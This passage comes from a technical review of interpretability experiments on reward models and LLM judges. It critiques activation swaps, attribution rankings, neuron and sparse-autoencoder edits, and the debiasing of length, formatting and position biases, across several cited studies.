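Nadaf attributes these results to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when a swap disables a late MLP, but nothing later in the network can repair the loss of an early layer. If so, the negative correlation is a real property of reward models. The numbers better fit another explanation, that the early swaps damage the model's processing of the text and some of the late swaps never reach the score.

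### What an effect of 30 points means

Nadaf does not give the reward difference for this pair, but Skywork's average difference on helpfulness pairs is 6.4. If this pair's difference matched that average, replacing the first MLP's output in the preferred response with its output from the dispreferred response would lower the reward by about 4.7 times the difference. A drop equal to the difference would make the two responses score the same, so the preferred response would score about 24 points below the dispreferred one.

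If the swapped-in state carried only the dispreferred response's faults, the score should not fall far below that of the dispreferred response itself. The swap more likely damaged the model's encoding of the text. The first MLP works on individual tokens before the network has combined much of the context, so copying its outputs by position gives each token of one response the early features of an unrelated token from the other. Later layers then receive features that match neither response, and the resulting low score is little evidence of why the model preferred the original.

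The attention sublayers with the largest effects on the correctness pair are more interesting because they lie in the middle of the network. But their effects are also too large. Skywork's average difference on correctness pairs is 4.5, so the three losses would be about 3.5, 3.1 and 2.9. Unless this pair has an unusually large difference, damage probably accounts for much of these effects too.

It is a little odd that the first MLP does not also have the largest effect on the correctness pair, since mismatched tokens should damage any response. The two answers in that pair may share more wording. A correct and an incorrect solution can have the same tokens in many positions, and swapping early-layer outputs at those positions changes little.

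Some independent evidence suggests that early layers matter to reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that neurons correlated with biases (features that should not affect the reward) lie mainly in early layers. Suppressing such neurons made the models less sensitive to these features. So an early MLP could well carry part of a real preference for, say, length or formatting. This would explain an effect of a few points, but not why the score fell so far below that of the response that supplied the state.

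Running the swap in the other direction would help tell the two accounts apart. If the first MLP carries the preference, copying its output from the preferred response into the dispreferred one should raise the score. If the swap mainly causes damage, the score should fall again. Nadaf's library already supports this, and running it on the pair would take another half hour. A second test would swap in states from an unrelated response. If the score also fell by about 30 points there, the effect would have little to do with the preference pair.

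### Why swapping the last MLP changed so little

No other sublayer follows the last MLP, so redundancy cannot explain its result. If its attribution difference was 5.60, a swap at the last token should have lowered the score by about that much. Nadaf's description leaves three possible reasons why it did not.

The swap may have missed the last token. Under the library's copying rule, this happens whenever the preferred response is longer, and the last MLP then has an effect of exactly zero. If the responses are the same length, the effect should match the attribution difference. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives a state from the middle of the other response, which would probably have a visible effect. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* found that an ordinary reward model's head gives largely incoherent scores when applied before the end of the text and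 meaningful scores only near the last token, so an MLP output from mid-response could move the score a long way in either direction. An effect near zero therefore suggests that the preferred response was longer.

If so, the copying rule would also tend to make effects shrink towards the end of the network, even if every layer mattered equally. A swap in layer 30 could reach the last token only through the attention sublayer in layer 31, while a swap in layer 0 could reach it through 31 later attention sublayers. Counting the tokens in the two responses would show whether this happened.

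Another possibility is that 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the score of a single response. The library stores each component's contribution to the preferred response, its contribution to the dispreferred response, and the difference. Nadaf writes that the ranking uses the size of the "contribution", but doesn't specify which of these he means. If the last MLP added 5.6 points to one response and 5.5 to the other, its attribution would look large, but swapping its output would change the score by only 0.1. The apparent conflict between attribution and swap would then come from comparing a score with a difference between scores.

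Normalisation could also play a part. Apart from dividing the final state by its root mean square, Llama models multiply each of its 4,096 entries by a learned gain. With g_i for the gain on entry i, the score is

r = Σ w_i g_i h_i / rms(h) + b

Each entry therefore counts in proportion to w_i g_i. Nadaf takes the reward direction from the head's weights, which leaves out the gains. For example, a state might have two entries, both with weight 1, with gains of 0.2 and 1.8 and differences between the responses of 5 and −0.5. Projecting the difference onto the weights gives 4.5, but including the gains gives 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Real gains may be far more even, in which case leaving them out would matter little.

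Nadaf writes that the contributions and the constant b add up to the model's own score to floating-point precision, and that the library's tests check this. But Nadaf also writes that the projections omit the normalisation, while the model's own score includes it. These claims can't both be true for a Llama model, except by coincidence. Anyone who repeats the experiment should fold the gains into the reward direction and divide by the root mean square from the unaltered run, then check the sum directly.

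The missed last token seems the most likely of the three explanations, because the copying rule always misses it when the preferred response is longer. An attribution that belongs to only one response would be almost as simple an explanation. Both are faults in the comparison and would not settle the question of redundancy. Later layers may still compensate for swaps of earlier MLPs, but Nadaf did not measure this.

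### How much the correlations establish

The p-values in the table overstate the evidence. Each one treats the 64 sublayers of a single run as independent observations, but neighbouring sublayers are not independent. Even a tiny p-value would apply only to that one pair of responses. For a claim about reward models, the relevant sample size is the number of pairs, which is three for each model.

Three pairs can establish little about a model's overall correlation. Treating Skywork's three correlations as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval for the mean of −0.73 to 0.21. For ArmoRM, the interval is −0.58 to 0.52. Either model could therefore have a modest positive correlation overall. Nadaf warns that each figure describes a specific example, but considers the general conclusion robust because it held across six combinations of model and type. The summary on Nadaf's software page, "negative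 to zero, never positive", fits the two averages, but two of the individual pairs had positive correlations.

The correlation also depends on the statistic used. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation was 0.125, while the Pearson correlation between the same two sets of values was 0.42 (p = 0.0005). Nadaf attributes such discrepancies to single extreme components.

Depth alone could also make the correlation negative. Attribution tends to grow towards the end of a network, because late sublayers produce output directly for the reward head. The effect of swapping a sublayer at every position tends to shrink with depth, because fewer layers remain to spread the change, and the copying rule may strengthen this trend. If attribution rose steadily with depth while the swap effect fell, also steadily, the rank correlation would be −1 for any pair of texts. Comparing only sublayers from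 similar depths would remove most of depth's influence on the correlation.

The two measurements also cover different positions. Attribution includes only what a sublayer writes at the last token, while the swap replaces the sublayer's output at every position up to the length of the shorter sequence. Swapping outputs only at the last token would make the comparison fairer and avoid the problem of matching words between responses.

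Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing a range of prompts, and computing time probably explains why Nadaf did not. At 30 minutes a pair, running all 695 pairs through one model would take about two weeks on one GPU. But according to the software page, each component takes about two forward passes, or 128 passes for 64 sublayers. That is 14 seconds per pass, which is very slow for an 8-billion-parameter model on this hardware. Most of the time is probably overhead, such as moving stored states between the GPU and main memory, and better code could remove much of it. Even at the current speed, 30 pairs would take only 15 hours.

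### Knockouts in other reward models

A larger study, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), supports a weaker version of Nadaf's conclusion. Mukherjee and Sitaram examined 64 open models that evaluate text. Most are LLM judges, but nine are scalar reward models, including both of Nadaf's and one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers intervened on five of these nine.

They tested components by knockout, which removes a component's output instead of replacing it with the output from another response. They ranked components by knockout effect and by attribution. In the scalar reward models, the two rankings correlated at 0.32. Components with larger attributions tended to have larger knockout effects, but the relationship was weak, with one ranking accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

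This result seems a better guide than Nadaf's negative averages. It covers more models, and it avoids the problem of mismatched positions because a knockout needs no second response. But a knockout measures something different from a swap, because it also finds components that matter equally to both responses. Mukherjee and Sitaram also give no interval or separate figures for the five reward models.

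They first obtained a correlation of about 0.97 for reward models using stored activations, but a check against random components showed that this figure was an artefact. The higher figure would have led them to conclude that attribution can almost perfectly replace intervention in reward models. Nadaf ran no comparable check, so an artefact in the opposite direction could have gone unnoticed in that work.

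Mukherjee and Sitaram explain the weak correlation in LLM judges by indirect effects, which attribution leaves out. The same explanation would fit reward models, and it doesn't require any special redundancy.

### Middle layers and human labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared how well different layers of the scalar reward models correlate with human judgements. The final score had a rank correlation of only 0.055 with the human labels, while the best layer, in the middle of the network, reached 0.355. They conclude that reward models, like the judges in their study, form the reward in the middle layers.

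A correlation of 0.055 is surprisingly low for models of this kind, given that two of them rank about 94% of Nadaf's test pairs correctly. It may be low because the calculation pools human ratings over prompts. Training doesn't fix the zero point of the reward scale for each prompt, so a model may add 10 points to every response to one prompt and subtract 10 from every response to another. Such a model could rank every pair correctly and still show almost no correlation with the pooled ratings. If the correlation was instead computed from differences within pairs, these offsets would cancel, and a more likely cause would be that the benchmark was designed to mislead evaluators.

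Picking the layer with the highest correlation can also exaggerate its advantage over the last layer. With 32 or more layers to choose from, the highest correlation will exceed the last layer's by chance alone, unless the researcher picks the layer on one set of examples and tests it on another. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this in a separate test of LLM judges that scored single answers, and the chosen layer beat the last one in only about half of the judges. They do not describe doing so for the reward models. A gain of 0.30 is probably too large to come from selection alone unless the sample was very small, but the true gain may be smaller.

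The pattern also appears outside preference tasks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested the hidden states of language models on a wide range of tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often near the middle. Reward models start as language models, so they may simply inherit middle layers rich in general information about a text, including information about its quality.

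These results don't contradict the depth of 0.90 in Skywork, because Nadaf measured at which layer the model's own reward difference appears along the reward direction, while Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well a layer predicts what people prefer. A middle layer could contain information that predicts human preferences well, but later layers might never use it, or might mix it with other influences, such as a bias toward longer responses. A high correlation in a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the score comes from there.

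Swapping the last token's residual stream at each layer in turn would directly measure the first layer at which the preferred response's state is enough to raise the dispreferred response's score, whether or not that state already lies along the reward direction. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a version of this experiment on LLM judges and found that swaps could change the verdict at layers well before those where they could decode it. If scalar reward models behave the same way, Skywork's preference would start to form well before 0.90 of its depth, but nobody appears to have published layer-by-layer swap results for a scalar reward model.

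## Swaps between differently trained models and edits to neurons or features

The swaps in Skywork and ArmoRM kept the model fixed and changed the text. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and copy a state from a second model. Both runs then have the same token at every position, so the positions already line up. This design shows what training changed inside the network, but not how two responses come to get different scores. To measure the effect on a preference, researchers have to make the swap for both responses in a pair and subtract one result from the other, as with zero ablation.

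The two models need the same architecture and, in practice, a common starting point. Reordering the neurons in an MLP sublayer doesn't change what the sublayer computes, so there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one network to have the same function as neuron 500 in a network that started from different random weights. In models fine-tuned from the same language model, neurons with the same index mostly have corresponding functions.

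Swaps whose results are guaranteed within one model also lose that guarantee between models. The states at the prompt tokens now differ between the runs because different weights produce them, so swapping them can change the score. Swapping the whole residual stream after layer ℓ creates a hybrid of the source model's layers up to ℓ and the target model's later layers and head, so it no longer transfers the source's score.

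### Reward models trained for helpfulness or harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova used this design to study why a reward model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness can do worse than one trained for a single objective. They trained 54 reward models, one for each combination of six small language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters), three versions of the training data and three random seeds. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

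To find the neurons tied to an objective, they averaged each neuron's activation over that objective's data and kept the top 10%. The sets for the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn in the same proportions from each layer. This baseline is higher than the roughly 10% expected if neurons were drawn at random from the whole network, because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers.

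Even so, random neurons are a weak baseline. Both reward models start from the same language model, so the two sets may overlap because they include neurons that were already highly active in that model. Comparing both sets with the original model's top 10% would test this. Measuring the overlap between two models trained with the same objective but different seeds would also help test it, and would show how much the selection varies by chance.

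Zeroing the top 10% of the harmless model's own neurons lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points. When the helpful model's own top 10% were zeroed, it lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own objective and hinders the other. But their results on XSTest, which contains both prompts a model should refuse and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, suggest a more mundane explanation.

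| Reward model | Should refuse, before → after | Should respond, before → after | Average before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% → 71.2% | 5.8% → 32.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpful | 11.5% → 27.5% | 91.4% → 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Mixed | 86.1% → 52.4% | 63.9% → 61.0% | 75.0% |

All six figures move towards 50%, the accuracy of a model that guesses. A model that nearly always prefers refusals gets almost every "should respond" pair wrong, so almost any damage to it will improve its accuracy on those pairs. On HH-RLHF data, the same ablation lowered the accuracy of the largest SmolLM2 models from about 74% to about 50%. The neurons clearly affect the score, but the gains on the opposing objective don't show that the neurons were suppressing it.

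Tanwar and Atanasova preferred zero ablation because mean ablation gave far more variable results, with accuracies from 7% to 79%. Their concern is reasonable, but results that stay near 50% may be stable only because the intervention has destroyed the preference.

The table is also only mixed evidence that training on both objectives causes interference. The mixed model is less accurate than the better specialist in each column, but its average is more than 20 points higher than either specialist's. The specialists mostly prefer refusing everything or answering everything, whereas the mixed model can tell some of the prompts apart. Better evidence of interference comes from LLMBar, which includes polished responses that fail to follow the instruction. On one adversarial subset, the harmless model scored 65%, the helpful model 23% and the mixed model 22%.

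### Do the shared neurons contain a conflict?

Tanwar and Atanasova next zeroed three groups of neurons in the mixed model. Zeroing the neurons shared by the helpful and harmless sets lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons found in only one set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. But a neuron counts as shared only if it is among the most active in both specialists, so zeroing the shared group probably removes more activity. A fairer control would zero other neurons that are just as active.

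The cross-model swap is the more informative test. Tanwar and Atanasova ran the models on the same text and copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpful model and then from the harmless one. They scored a task +1 if both swaps moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

| Neurons copied | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
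|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random baseline for shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Found in only one set | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random baseline for those in one set | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The score of −0.500 is hard to explain by damage. Damage should push accuracy towards chance whichever model supplies the states, which would give a positive score, as random neurons did. The shared neurons therefore seem to carry something specific to each specialist, most likely its tendency to favour refusals or answers.

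The evidence is much weaker outside refusals. On the 17 helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons scored below zero on eight, above zero on seven and zero on two. Most of the harmlessness tasks test the same choice between refusing and answering, so they amount to fewer independent tests than there are tasks. The measure records only the direction of a change, so a shift of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20 points.

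The baselines are also hard to interpret. One group of random neurons scored exactly 0 on all eight harmlessness tasks, while the other averaged 0.375. Tanwar and Atanasova describe the neurons found in only one set as similar to their random baseline, but the two score 0.375 and 0 on harmlessness tasks.

These results don't establish a conflict within individual neurons. The swap replaces the activations of the whole shared group at once, so some of its neurons could carry the helpful model's tendency and others the harmless model's. The opposite effects also don't show that a conflict harms the mixed model, because two specialists that behave in opposite ways should push it in opposite directions through any neurons that influence refusals. A direct test would copy a specialist's shared-neuron activations into the mixed model on pairs that the mixed model gets wrong and the specialist gets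 right. If this corrected those pairs but spoiled others that depend on the opposing objective, competition over the same neurons would be a much better explanation.

### One layer in a language model

*Alignment is Localized* makes a stronger claim about location. It compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs. Both are policy models with no reward head, so the study measures the difference in log-probability between the two responses:

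m = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Copying states from the tuned model into the base model raised m, mostly in the middle layers. The paper singles out layer 8 of 16 (counting from zero) as a bottleneck for human preferences. Even if that is right, the finding concerns how a model writes preferred responses, and a reward model could compute its score elsewhere. Instruction tuning also teaches a model chat format and how to follow requests, so a difference between these two models need not come from preferences.

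The layer-by-layer pattern is odd if the swaps replaced the residual stream at every position, as the description suggests. With a swap after the last layer, the hybrid network is the tuned model in everything except the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it should have nearly the tuned model's value of m. Yet the paper reports little effect in late layers. Either tuning barely changed m, in which case there was little to locate, or the swaps covered less than the whole stream.

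Swaps from the base model into the tuned one also changed little. The paper interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information. In terms of recovery and loss, it would mean that the tuned middle layers are enough to raise m but not necessary, because the rest of the tuned model can keep m high without them. These layers would therefore not be a bottleneck.

Other results suggest that the swaps may have disrupted the base model. In one test, keeping only four directions of the tuned states at layer 9 gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. If these are changes in m, an effect of 160 multiplies the relative odds of the preferred response by about 10⁶⁹. Four numbers per token can hold very little information about a text, so if they are enough to produce the full effect, the effect probably has little to do with which response is better. The paper instead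 interprets the small number of directions as evidence that alignment is simple. Summed log-probabilities also depend on length, so a swap that makes every token less likely will favour the shorter response.

Controls could rule this out, but the result of the random-noise control is also puzzling. Replacing a layer's states with noise reportedly barely changed m. Noise throughout a layer should ruin the model's predictions and change both log-probabilities a lot, so m should also change unless these effects happened to cancel within pairs or across them.

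The statistical support for layer 8 comes from LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. For each layer, the study measured the distance between the two models' states at the final token, then used the 16 distances to predict the effect of the swaps. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign means that pairs with a larger distance at layer 8 tended to have a smaller effect, the opposite of what one would expect if the change at layer 8 produced the gain.

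LASSO is also a poor tool for choosing among neighbouring layers. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a pair with a large distance at layer 8 will usually have large distances at layers 7 and 9 too. When several predictors carry almost the same information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. Another sample of 80 pairs could easily have led it to pick a different layer. Repeating the regression on resampled pairs and counting how often LASSO kept layer 8 would have tested this.

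The coefficient is also tiny. The study standardised the distances but not the effects, so a one-standard-deviation increase in distance predicts a fall of 0.18 in the effect, compared with mean effects of about 160, if those are in the same units.

### Where a change acts and where training stored it

Even a convincing cross-model swap would leave open what training changed in the component itself. Write f(θ, z) for the output of a component with weights θ and input z, and use T and B for the tuned and base models. The difference between the two outputs then has two parts:

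f(θ_T, z_T) − f(θ_B, z_B) = [f(θ_T, z_B) − f(θ_B, z_B)] + [f(θ_T, z_T) − f(θ_T, z_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the component's new weights, and the second is the effect of its new input from earlier layers. Activation patching inserts both, so a component whose weights did not change in training can still have a large effect by passing on changes from earlier layers.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a component's weights into the base model and let that model compute the activations. This isolates the effect of the component's own weights from the effect of the inputs it receives. They applied both weight and activation swaps to base and instruction-tuned Llama models, and compared how much of an internal direction associated with following an instruction each swap restored.

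For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching to neurons in shallow layers. Removing the attention heads from the tuned model badly reduced its performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. The shallow neurons had a large effect in both tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues infer that these neurons hold much of what training added, while the heads collect and route the result.

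They also traced which earlier neurons feed the 20 most important heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged 35% across six tasks and reached 54% for the best-matching head. This supports a link between the two groups, though many neurons did not overlap. The researchers could find a strong enough internal direction only for these six tasks, so the pattern may be less clear in others.

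The experiment did not involve reward models, but the distinction applies to the two studies above. The late neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova selected, and layer 8 in *Alignment is Localized*, may mostly receive the effects of changes that training made earlier in the network. Tanwar and Atanasova could test this on their existing models by copying the shared neurons' weights, instead of their activations, from each specialist into the mixed model.

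Computing time is an obstacle for larger models. Testing every neuron's weights in the 3-billion-parameter Llama took about 25 hours on three consumer GPUs. A gradient estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons, but the overlap fell to 53% at 8 billion parameters and 49% at 13 billion. Here too, the top candidates need to be checked with a real swap.

### Editing neurons to remove a bias

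If researchers have found the right components, changing them should repair a faulty reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tries this for five superficial features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, the researchers correlated each neuron's activation at the last token with the amount of each feature. They fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values whenever the model scored a response.

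Because the edit applies to both responses, it removes any difference between them carried by those neurons. The researchers also tried replacing the neuron values in one response's run with those from the other's. This swap removes the same difference, but the medians gave better accuracy, possibly because values from another response fit the rest of the run less well. However, medians can also create an off-distribution state.

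They edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the worse answer has it in hard pairs.

| Method | GRM easy | GRM hard | FsfairX easy | FsfairX hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |
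| Fixed penalty for length | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

The neuron edit changed accuracy only slightly. On hard pairs, it raised accuracy by about two points in GRM and lowered it by almost one point in FsfairX. Two methods that use only the final score and the length of the response had far larger effects on hard pairs, but they reduced accuracy on easy ones. On RewardBench, the neuron edit improved both models' overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

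The researchers also used the edited reward models to choose training data for language models, and most of the resulting models did better. With GRM's choices, for example, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. With FsfairX's, it rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. But the edit barely changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer response (63.2% before, 63.4% after), so a weaker length bias probably doesn't explain the second gain, which is small enough to come from ordinary variation between training runs.

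Selecting neurons by their correlation with length may be part of the problem, because that correlation is not a reliable measure of a neuron's effect on the score. A more direct method would be to rank neurons by how much setting each one to its median value reduces the reward difference.

### Removing sparse features

With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can edit learned features instead of individual neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things. The researcher removes one feature from a state and rebuilds the state from the rest. The work on hand-edited responses mentioned earlier was an early attempt at this, on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The model also penalised web addresses heavily, and removing the five leading features for them did not eliminate the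 penalty, so those features explained at most part of it.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had more success with formatting in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, then removed the top ten whenever the reward model scored a response. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, including the Skywork model, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average, and overall performance was roughly unchanged.

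This is the clearest case in which finding part of a reward model's computation helped to repair the model. The repair probably worked better than the neuron edit because the matched pairs isolate formatting, whereas a correlation across ordinary responses mixes formatting with whatever tends to accompany it.

The location of the formatting features is less certain than the repair. Most of those found were in layers 1 to 3, but Sun, Yu and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, so the features could be just as common in later layers. Their autoencoders came from the original language model and reconstructed the reward models' states poorly after layer 9. Even in the early layers, replacing a state with its reconstruction typically changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points without removing any features, so the effect of removing features should be measured against a reconstructed state that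 keeps them all.

Features this early are also close to the input, so removing them may have much the same effect as deleting the asterisks and hash signs from the text, which a developer could do before scoring. Editing features would be more useful for a bias that developers can't remove by deleting characters, such as a preference for a confident tone.

In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) use sparse features to repair the training data rather than edit the reward model's states. They trained an autoencoder at three-quarters of a reward model's depth and picked 32 features that differed between preferred and dispreferred responses and were rated by GPT-4o as strongly related to safety. They then ranked the training pairs by how strongly these features separated the two responses, and trained new reward models on altered data.

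Reversing the labels on the top 5% of pairs cut the 1-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its general chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences instead cut safety accuracy to 77.7% and chat accuracy to 57.5%. Dropping the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy to 94.2%.

These results show that the features are good at finding pairs about safety. Li and colleagues never altered the features while the reward model was running, so the results don't establish that it uses them to compute its score. A text classifier trained to recognise safety topics might have chosen equally useful pairs.

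A feature can score highly in a search and still have little effect on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the scores used to select features with the measured effects of changing those features in four language models. The scores were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and between 21% and 50% had the wrong sign, depending on the model. Scores could be more accurate for a reward model's features, but a large difference in activation between preferred and dispreferred responses is only a reason to test a feature.

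*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that the head computes the score from sparse features. A developer can change how much a feature counts by changing its weight in the head. This makes the last step of the computation easy to inspect, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers produce each feature, and it reveals little about reward models without a built-in autoencoder.

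## Interventions on language models that judge answers

An LLM judge with two answers in its prompt has to compare them in a single run, which a scalar reward model never does. The state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so the states over the first answer cannot depend on the second. The comparison therefore cannot start before the second answer, and its result must reach the last token of the prompt by the final layer, because the verdict is predicted from that token. A researcher can look between these limits for the layer at which the decision forms.

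Judges that grade one answer at a time are closer to reward models, because both read one response and return a number. But the judge's number is a token, usually from a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and the prompt often puts an instruction between the answer and the rating. This instruction makes swaps easier because it is the same in both runs, so its tokens line up when counted from the end of the prompt, even if the two answers differ in length.

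### When a swap changes a pairwise verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for where 41 open judge models form their decisions. They gave each judge the same two answers in both orders, copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other, and recorded whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at ten depths and defined the causal decision depth as the shallowest one at which the swap changed the verdict on more than half of a judge's test items. The median across judges was 0.58 of the model's depth, or about layer 19 of 32.

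They also used the logit lens to measure when the verdict becomes readable. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Its output first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, a swap could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens output first matched it. The last token's state can apparently hold the information that determines the verdict in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding cannot. Nadaf's crystallisation depth also misses information in this form.

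The figure of 0.58 is rough because each judge had only 8 to 12 test items, and because taking the first depth that passes a threshold biases the estimate towards early depths. If a swap at some depth would change 40% of a judge's verdicts in the long run, it will still change more than half of ten verdicts about 17% of the time, and there may be several such depths before the true onset. This bias probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.58 and 0.91, which is about three steps on the grid.

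The choice of source run also limits what the experiment can find. Reversing the order changes only the positions of the answers, so the same answer is better in both runs. If the last token's state represents "the answer with the worked example is better" by layer 10, that part of the state would be the same in both runs, and copying it would do nothing. The swap therefore finds the layer at which the judge has turned its preference into a position, though the preference itself may form earlier. To test this, a researcher could keep the order fixed and take the source state from a run in which the better answer has been made worse.

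Mukherjee and Sitaram left out two judges because the swap didn't change the verdict on a majority of items at any depth. A swap after the last layer always transfers the source run's verdict. If the tested depths extend that far, these judges must have chosen the same position in both answer orders on at least half of their items, so both runs had the same verdict and the swap couldn't change it. Milder position bias could make the measured depth too late in other judges.

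### Decodable, influential and used information

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about information in a judge's states. The information is decodable if a separate classifier can extract it, influential if changing it changes the verdict, and used if the judge relied on it to reach that verdict.

Their evidence for decodability comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more polished answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. Small classifiers trained on the same judges' internal states reached 84.6%. Much of this accuracy may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifiers still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for classifiers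 trained on shuffled labels.

So the states contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. This doesn't show that the judge identifies the right answer and then discards it, because the classifier learned from human labels and may depend on a direction that no later layer uses. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues had a disconnected direction, which could be decoded but had no effect on the output. It also had a dormant direction, which could affect the output although the network didn't use it.

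Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown that information can be decoded from the judges' internal states and that these states influence verdicts, but not that the judges used the information the classifiers found. The two properties also seem unrelated across judges. The depth at which a swap first changed a judge's verdict barely correlated (0.06) with how much the classifier improved on that judge's verdicts.

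Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, took a similar approach to judges that score one answer from 1 to 10. One test put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. They estimated a direction for each type of bias from the judge's internal states with and without such cues, then added or subtracted it at one layer. Adding it to ordinary answers reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from answers with a cue restored the original ones. Random directions of the same length had roughly a tenth of the effect.

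Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the score, but they do not claim that the judge normally uses it when scoring answers. The size of the effect can't show whether it does, because they chose the steering strength to shift scores as far as possible while keeping the output valid and the ranking of answers largely intact.

### Position and length bias

Removing something that is active in ordinary runs gives better evidence that the model uses it than adding something to those runs does. Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the attention heads they had ranked highest for position bias, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the selection did not merely fit one dataset. About half of the bias remained, and it must run through other components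 or through heads that compensate.

Researchers found a set of directions in the residual stream associated with length bias and removed the part of each state along them. Their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests that the edited judges slightly favoured shorter answers. Agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing a judge's length bias does not necessarily make it better at rewarding quality.

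Steering along the bias directions changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. The slope of the effect rose steeply, from 0.13 at 20% of the network's depth to 1.70 at 90%. Some of this increase is expected because, as in Nadaf's final-layer interventions, a vector added near the output passes through fewer layers. A strong steering effect in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the bias arises there.

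Attribution was a poor guide to which components mattered. Its ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking by knockout effect, about the same as in scalar reward models. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the knockout effect peaked at layer 18. Attribution leaves out indirect effects, which Mukherjee and Sitaram calculate make up 82% of the bias effect. More of the indirect effect ran through MLPs (0.63) than through attention (0.39). These figures come from separate calculations, so they need not sum to 1.

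### Tracing one error to a rating

For judges that grade a single answer, Mukherjee and Sitaram place the decision at 0.9 to 1.0 of the network's depth, later than in any other format they tested. This is close to the 0.90 that Nadaf measured in Skywork. But the source run for a pair comes from reversing the order of the answers, which is impossible with a single answer, so the figure must come from a different comparison than the 0.58 for pairs.

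In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5: Themis, built on Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4o insert one error into each summary, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a misspelling. They then copied sublayer outputs from the run on the intact summary into the run on the damaged one and calculated recovery. When the error changed the number of tokens, they used a text-comparison program to match the remaining tokens and skipped positions with no match. This matching works well because the summaries are otherwise identical.

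At the changed token, the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 had the largest effects. At the last token, attention mattered most in layers 13 to 15, and MLPs mattered more in the layers above. The rating was readable with the logit lens from about layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The simplest interpretation is that early MLPs register the error, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later MLPs convert it into a rating.

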